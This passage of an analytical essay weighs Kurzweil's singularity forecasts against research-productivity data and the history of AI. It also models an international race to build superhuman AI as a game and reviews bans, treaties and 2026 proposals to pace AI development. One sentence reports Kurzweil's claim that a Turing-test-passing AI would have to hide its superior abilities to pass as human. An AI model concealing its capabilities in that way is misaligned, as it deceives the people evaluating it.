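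The genome argument limits how long a description of the brain's design needs to be, at least if one takes for granted the body that carries out the genome's instructions. It is little help in estimating how hard the design is to discover, since a short program can take a very long time to find. Allen and Greaves could accept Kurzweil's figure and still expect neuroscience to progress slowly.

Developers then built capable AI without settling the question. They trained large neural networks, which only loosely resemble the brain, on huge amounts of text and other data. Allen and Greaves had written that nobody could create the necessary software without a "scientifically deep understanding of cognition". That now looks wrong for most of what AI can do. Their description of neuroscience may be accurate, but the brake applies to building AI by understanding the brain, which developers mostly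 did not do.

Kurzweil also expected brain science to matter more than it did, although he suggested another method too. In 2001 he proposed training large neural networks to understand documents, and predicted that by the 2010s computers would learn to read well enough for people to have them read all the world's literature. Developers began training language models in a similar way towards the end of that decade. But Kurzweil called copying the brain the "most compelling scenario", so he deserves more credit for predicting the outcome than for predicting the method.

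The history of neural networks also supports his view that hardware was holding software back. Kurzweil recalls visiting the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in 1964 and seeing a single-layer network that failed when he changed the size or font of printed letters. Rosenblatt thought more layers would solve the problem but had not yet tried adding them. Networks with many layers became practical only in the 2010s. By Kurzweil's figures, a dollar bought 2.8 billion times as much computing in 2016 as in 1969.

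### Diminishing returns to research

The complexity brake is one version of a more general worry, that each discovery makes the next one harder. A small change to Kurzweil's model shows what is at stake. Let W be the stock of knowledge, k a positive constant and φ a measure of how much existing knowledge helps to produce more:

dW/dt = k·W^φ

The growth of W depends on φ:

- If φ is below 1, W eventually grows like a power of time, t^(1/(1−φ)). With φ = 1/2, it grows like t².
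- If φ equals 1, W grows exponentially, as in Kurzweil's basic model.
- If φ is above 1, W becomes infinite at a finite time, 1/[(φ − 1)·k·W0^(φ−1)], where W0 is the starting value. Some physical limit would have to intervene first.

Kurzweil's basic model is therefore a boundary case, and a slightly higher or lower φ leads to a very different future. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured something close to φ and found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

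To estimate φ from this figure, let S be the number of researchers, so that dW/dt = k·S·W^φ. W then grows at a steady rate only if S grows at (1 − φ) times that rate. An 18-fold rise over the roughly 43 years of their data is about 6.7% a year, while chip density grew at about 35% a year, both compounded continuously, so φ is about 0.8. With a fixed number of researchers, chip density would have grown only as the fifth power of time. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which puts φ at roughly −2.

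These figures contradict the idea that knowledge alone kept the trend going, since much of the progress came from growing budgets and staff. AI might change this, because if machines do research, the research workforce grows with technology itself. If it grows as W^γ, the exponent in the equation becomes φ + γ. In the model, a γ of just 0.2 would restore exponential growth for chips, and anything higher would produce an explosion.

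In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gave reasons to expect slower progress. He argued that good ideas get harder to find, that a process can improve only as fast as its slowest essential part, and that physical limits eventually constrain growth. For example, faster researchers would still have to wait for factories and experiments, which would keep γ low. He also argued that large gains in hardware have often brought much smaller gains in performance. Vinge raised the same worry with his half-joking formula, in which software improves only with the logarithm of hardware. The most important open question here is probably how much of AI research can proceed without new factories or slow experiments.

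Economic growth provides a broader test. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the economy's underlying growth rate would keep doubling about every decade, and that recessions would be shallow and short. At that pace, growth would have risen from 3.5% a year, which he gave as the Federal Reserve's "speed limit", to 7% by 2011 and about 20% by 2026. The American economy has instead grown by around 2% a year on average, and the recession that began in late 2007 was the deepest since the 1930s. Letters from Prometheus reports that American productivity rose by 36% between 1990 and 2004 but by only 18% between 2005 and 2019.

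Kurzweil argued that official statistics miss improvements in quality and so overstate inflation by at least one percentage point a year. A correction of that size would be important to economists, but it is far too small to close the gap.

AI may yet raise growth, but mainstream forecasts are far below the growth that Kurzweil's doublings imply. Letters from Prometheus cites estimates by Goldman Sachs, that AI could raise productivity by 16 to 33% in total over one or two decades, and by McKinsey, that it could add up to 4% a year. New technology can take years to affect productivity, so the shortfall is stronger evidence against Kurzweil's economic forecast than of limits on what AI can do.

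### Where AI stands

AI has improved much faster than the economy. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil pointed to systems that wrote essays, passed bar exams and turned plain-language instructions into computer code. Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that progress in AI capabilities had sped up. General superhuman AI does not exist yet, but it is much closer than Allen and Greaves expected.

Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level in some fields before others. He wrote that an AI able to pass his version of the Turing test would already exceed the best humans in most fields, and would have to hide this to pass as human. Human-level AI by 2029 is now a reasonable forecast, and so is superhuman AI by 2030, the end of the period in which Vinge expected it.

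Better methods and better hardware have both contributed to this progress. In the 2024 book Kurzweil credited algorithmic innovations and large amounts of data with breakthroughs that came sooner than even experts expected. In 2001 he thought hardware was improving faster than software, estimating that the price-performance of processors doubled every year and the productivity of software development every six years. Productivity in writing software is not the same as the efficiency of a training method, however.

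Kurzweil's estimate of the brain holds up better than his estimate of prices. At 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, a brain would perform about 2 × 10^25 in its first thirty years. Some of the largest training runs have used about 10^26 operations, roughly five times as many. The similarity may be a coincidence, since a language model learns very differently from a child, but it suggests that he was not far wrong about the amount of computing required. Companies got that much computing before it became cheap, by spending far more than $1,000.

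The evidence therefore supports Kurzweil's rough date for human-level AI better than it supports his mechanism. He expected cheap hardware and brain science to lead there, but developers have come close with large budgets and better algorithms. He may still prove right that the tools from each stage speed up the next, and AI systems that help to improve their successors would be a clear case. Such a feedback loop could have produced the faster progress that Epoch AI reported, but so could bigger budgets or a few unusually good ideas from human researchers. A better test would be whether progress continues at the same pace when budgets and research staff stop growing.

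## Whether governments and companies could choose to stop

### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil at a conference in autumn 1998 and came away alarmed. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) accepted much of Kurzweil's forecast, including computers a million times more powerful by 2030, but thought people should refuse to bring it about. He worried that the products of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building devices at the scale of molecules) might copy themselves, and that small groups could misuse these technologies without large facilities or rare materials. He thought defences would be about as dangerous as the threats, so he saw relinquishment as the only realistic choice.

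Joy's precedent was the United States' unilateral, unconditional decision to stop developing biological weapons. He thought verifying that people had given up forbidden work would be difficult but possible. Verification is harder when forbidden work resembles legitimate work, and companies were pursuing all three technologies for ordinary commercial reasons. He therefore wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, new protection for trade secrets, and scientists willing to report violations at personal cost.

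Kurzweil replied to Joy in *Promise and Peril* (2000), warning that relinquishing technology would be economic suicide and would drive research underground. He argued that nanotechnology comes from a general trend towards smaller devices, which many separate projects pursue for different reasons. But he accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that asked researchers to give up devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also wanted regulators to oversee the field and police to use computer-assisted surveillance. He wrote that he and Joy still disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment.

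That is a large concession, because if developers can give up one dangerous design and governments can help enforce the rule, competition does not defeat every ban. The dispute is then about which bans are narrow enough to work. A ban on training the most capable AI systems might be narrow enough if only a few companies can train them. However, a nanotechnologist who gives up free-living replicators can still sell most of what nanotechnology offers, whereas a company that gives up superhuman AI gives up the main thing it is competing for.

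The philosopher Max More replied more harshly in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He expected less cautious developers to refuse even fine-grained limits, so he compared unilateral relinquishment to unilateral disarmament and urged open societies to speed up development. His advice depends on what each side expects the other to do, which a simple game-theory model can make precise.

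### A game with two players

Suppose two governments can each race to build superhuman AI or stop. The table gives only one government's payoffs because the two governments' payoffs are symmetric.

| | The other stops | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 3 | 1 |
| **Race** | 4 | 2 |

Two governments each choose whether to race to build superhuman AI or stop. If both stop, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. Whatever the other does, a government gets one point more by racing than by stopping, so both race, although both would prefer that both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it fits Vinge's claim that the advantage is too compelling for anyone to give up.

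Vinge's governments are also in deadly fear of the technology, however, and the table leaves that out. Let p be the probability, in both governments' view, that the first superhuman system ruins everyone, and count ruin as zero. Every payoff except the one for both stopping then shrinks by a factor of (1 − p). With p at 0.4, the table becomes:

| | The other stops | The other races |
|---|---|---|
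| **Stop** | 3 | 0.6 |
| **Race** | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Now a government that expects the other to stop does better by stopping too, provided 4(1 − p) is less than 3, which means p is above 0.25. But if it expects the other to race, it still does better by racing, because 2(1 − p) is more than 1 − p for any p below 1. If it stopped while the other raced, it would still share the risk of ruin and would lose the prize.

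Fear of ruin thus turns the dilemma into a problem of trust, in which each side should stop only if it thinks the other is likely enough to stop too. If p is the risk of ruin and q is the probability that the other side stops, stopping is the better choice when q is above (1 − p)/(3p). A government that puts the risk of ruin at 30% needs to be about 78% sure that its rival will stop. At a 40% risk it needs to be 50% sure, and at 60% only about 22%.

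Verification can help even governments that feel no fear. Suppose both agree to stop, and each would catch the other cheating with probability d, early enough to start racing again. The expected value of cheating is then (1 − p)(4 − 2d). For governments without fear, p is zero, and cheating is worth less than the 3 they get from keeping the agreement whenever d is above one half. Inspectors who catch cheating more often than not would therefore be enough to make the agreement hold.

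The 25% threshold depends on the numbers chosen. If ruin counts as −L instead of zero, because extinction is far worse than losing a race, the threshold becomes 1/(4 + L), which is 5% when L is 16. In 2022 the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10%, according to Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). That estimate could be above or below the threshold, depending on L.

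Grace, who works at AI Impacts, set up a similar game with different payoffs. A player who builds loses one unit, a lone builder takes ten from the other player, and everyone loses ten in a catastrophe. At a 50% chance of catastrophe, the best policy is to copy the other player. Her payoffs imply that racing is best whatever the other player does if the chance is below 45%, and never best if it is above 90%.

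### Why a race could still happen

Vinge could accept all this and still expect a race, for three reasons. One is the number of players. If a single racer is enough to make everyone else's restraint useless, a government that puts the risk at 40% and faces nine independent rivals needs to be about 93% sure that each of them will hold back.

Players may also disagree about the danger. A government that puts the risk at 10% gets 3.6 points by racing alone, so without an enforceable agreement it races whatever others do. A rival that puts the risk at 60% then gets 0.8 by joining in and 0.4 by staying out, so the less worried player's decision leads it to race too. But even the less worried player prefers a verified agreement, which gives it 3 points, to both racing, which gives it 1.8.

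Finally, governments or companies may secretly break an agreement to stop, as Vinge expected of military research. Even suspicion of cheating can undermine the agreement, because each side then trusts the other less.

Racing may not be the best response to a rival who races if safety work helps everyone. Grace modelled a player whose rival puts all its effort into speed. The model assumes that AI has a 7% chance of causing doom if it isn't made safe, and that half of the player's safety work also benefits the rival. The player then does best by putting all its effort into safety and letting the rival win, because a fairly safe system built by the rival is better than an unsafe one built by the player. Grace says that the models are probably not very good and that small changes in the assumptions alter the result. But they do show that a rival's racing is not a sufficient reason to race.

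### When competition selects a technology

The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a longer-term account in 2015, which he called military–economic adaptationism. Societies that adopt a technology that makes them richer or stronger tend to defeat or outgrow those that don't, and others copy them to survive. Competition therefore limits which technologies a society can do without, whatever its members want. Dafoe thought that people's choices can shape a technology a great deal in one country over a few years, but that competition matters more across many societies and long periods.

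On this account, rivals in contact with each other find it hard to refuse a technology that helps decide which of them wins. Tokugawa Japan, largely closed to foreign rivals, did little to improve its firearms for two centuries. Its rulers began to modernise their forces after American warships arrived in 1853.

Superhuman AI would meet these conditions if its builders kept control of it. If it ruined everyone, competition would not select it in Dafoe's sense, because selection depends on adopters of a technology faring differently from those who refuse it. Competition could still push people into building it by mistake.

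Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) restated the inevitability claim in *The future of AI is already written*, published by Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. They compared humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where people can put barriers in its way but cannot keep it from the valley floor. They argued that inventions appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. For example, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886.

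Such coincidences are good evidence that an invention rarely depends on one person. They are weaker evidence that a ban would fail, since no government was trying to stop Hall or Héroult.

Barnett and colleagues argue that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, though people may be able to delay it. They address nuclear power and human cloning as possible counterexamples. Governments can restrict nuclear power, they argue, because coal and gas do the same job. They say human cloning has been feasible for only about a generation and would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. They consider nuclear weapons a better test because nothing else can replace them, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them.

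The history of nuclear weapons supports part of this argument. The United States built them during a world war, and its 1946 proposal to put atomic energy under international control failed. But only nine states have them today, although many more could build them. This history is therefore stronger evidence that someone will build a decisive weapon than that nearly everyone who can will do so. Restraint by most states is less reassuring for superhuman AI than for nuclear weapons, because one builder might be enough.

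In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago objected that the Mechanize argument cannot be proved wrong, because its defenders can say that any technology people gave up was not decisive. That is a fair complaint about how they treat past cases, though they do commit themselves in advance about AI. Drago also noted that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, so societies do not always adopt a useful invention, even one they already have. He found it odd that Mechanize needs to recruit people to reach a goal it thinks is inevitable. But Mechanize claims only that its staff can bring the date forward, which is consistent with thinking the goal is inevitable.

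Grace argued that restraint is common. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s. Researchers paused early work on recombinant DNA and then agreed on rules for it. Valuable inventions can also go undeveloped for years without any opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concluded that economic forces are weaker than people think, and that countries often become similarly cautious without a treaty because they share interests or a practice becomes stigmatised.

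These cases are evidence against the claim that every profitable technology arrives as soon as it can. Most are less relevant to Vinge's argument, because a country that ran the vaccine trials would not have gained power over the others. Both sides agree that delay is possible, but they disagree about whether people can hold back when a rival could quickly gain a large advantage. Two well-documented precedents are relevant to this question.

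### Human cloning and biological weapons

After researchers in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton stopped federal funding for research on human cloning, and other governments took similar steps. Dave Karpf, in *the myth of technological inevitability*, recalls that writers in *Wired* magazine expected a rogue laboratory or China to go ahead anyway. Almost thirty years later, nobody has shown that a cloned person exists. Clonaid, a company with ties to a religious sect, announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced evidence. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so biology alone probably doesn't explain the absence of human clones.

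The most famous violation in a related field also happened in China, where the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Other scientists condemned the work, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. China enforced a limit that many people had expected it to ignore. Still, Barnett and colleagues are right that a country gains little from cloning within a politician's career, and few parents want it, so the restraint required little sacrifice.

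Biological weapons are a harder test, because a major power cheated. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned their development and possession. The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The convention still has no inspectorate, and talks on adding verification collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

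Vinge's expectation that someone would cheat was correct in this case. But the Soviet programme did not lead the United States to resume its own, and it gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its officials thought biological weapons had little military use. In terms of the game, the United States lost little by being left behind, so it could stop even while the other side raced.

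Superhuman AI would probably be much more useful than either technology, which makes cheating more tempting and more dangerous. A treaty survived almost twenty years of Soviet violations, but one undetected violation might produce a superhuman system. The largest AI training runs need big data centres full of specialised chips, which would help inspectors. That advantage shrinks as better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability.

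### What people did in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Their request has not slowed anyone so far, but it makes sense in both versions of the game, because verification can make stopping worthwhile whether or not the players fear ruin.

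In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build the next one. Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He therefore agrees with Vinge that development can't feasibly be stopped, but thinks it can be slowed.

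Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will also try waiting 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a counterexample to the idea that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. But it is short enough for Anthropic to remain competitive, so it is weak evidence that a company would give up its position.

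OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on November 30 that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only when safeguards are adequate. The companies have not yet made such an agreement. The limits would be based on how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. If he is right, companies could officially comply with the limits while still racing to build more capable AI.

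Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Congress has not passed the bill. As an American law, it would also face the old objection that rivals abroad could continue developing such systems.

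The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is international but much weaker. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on November 9. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta, which are among the parties a binding agreement would need most, did not sign.

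Since November 19, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to such computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Nobody has yet measured how much the licensing rule slows Chinese companies.

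The chip rule restrains China but leaves American companies free to race. It could make an agreement to stop easier by reducing the number of countries able to build superhuman AI. But it could also persuade Chinese leaders that the United States wants to win, which would give them less reason to trust an American offer to stop.

American companies might lose less ground by slowing down than they would in the game. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that Chinese companies learn from American models by training on their outputs, and could steal models or methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the American lead would shrink more slowly than if Chinese companies did all their own research. This effect would weaken as Chinese companies caught up and relied more on their own research.

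Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks to coordinate with China on safety. In his November essay he welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help both governments respond to an accident, but neither could use it to check whether the other had stopped.
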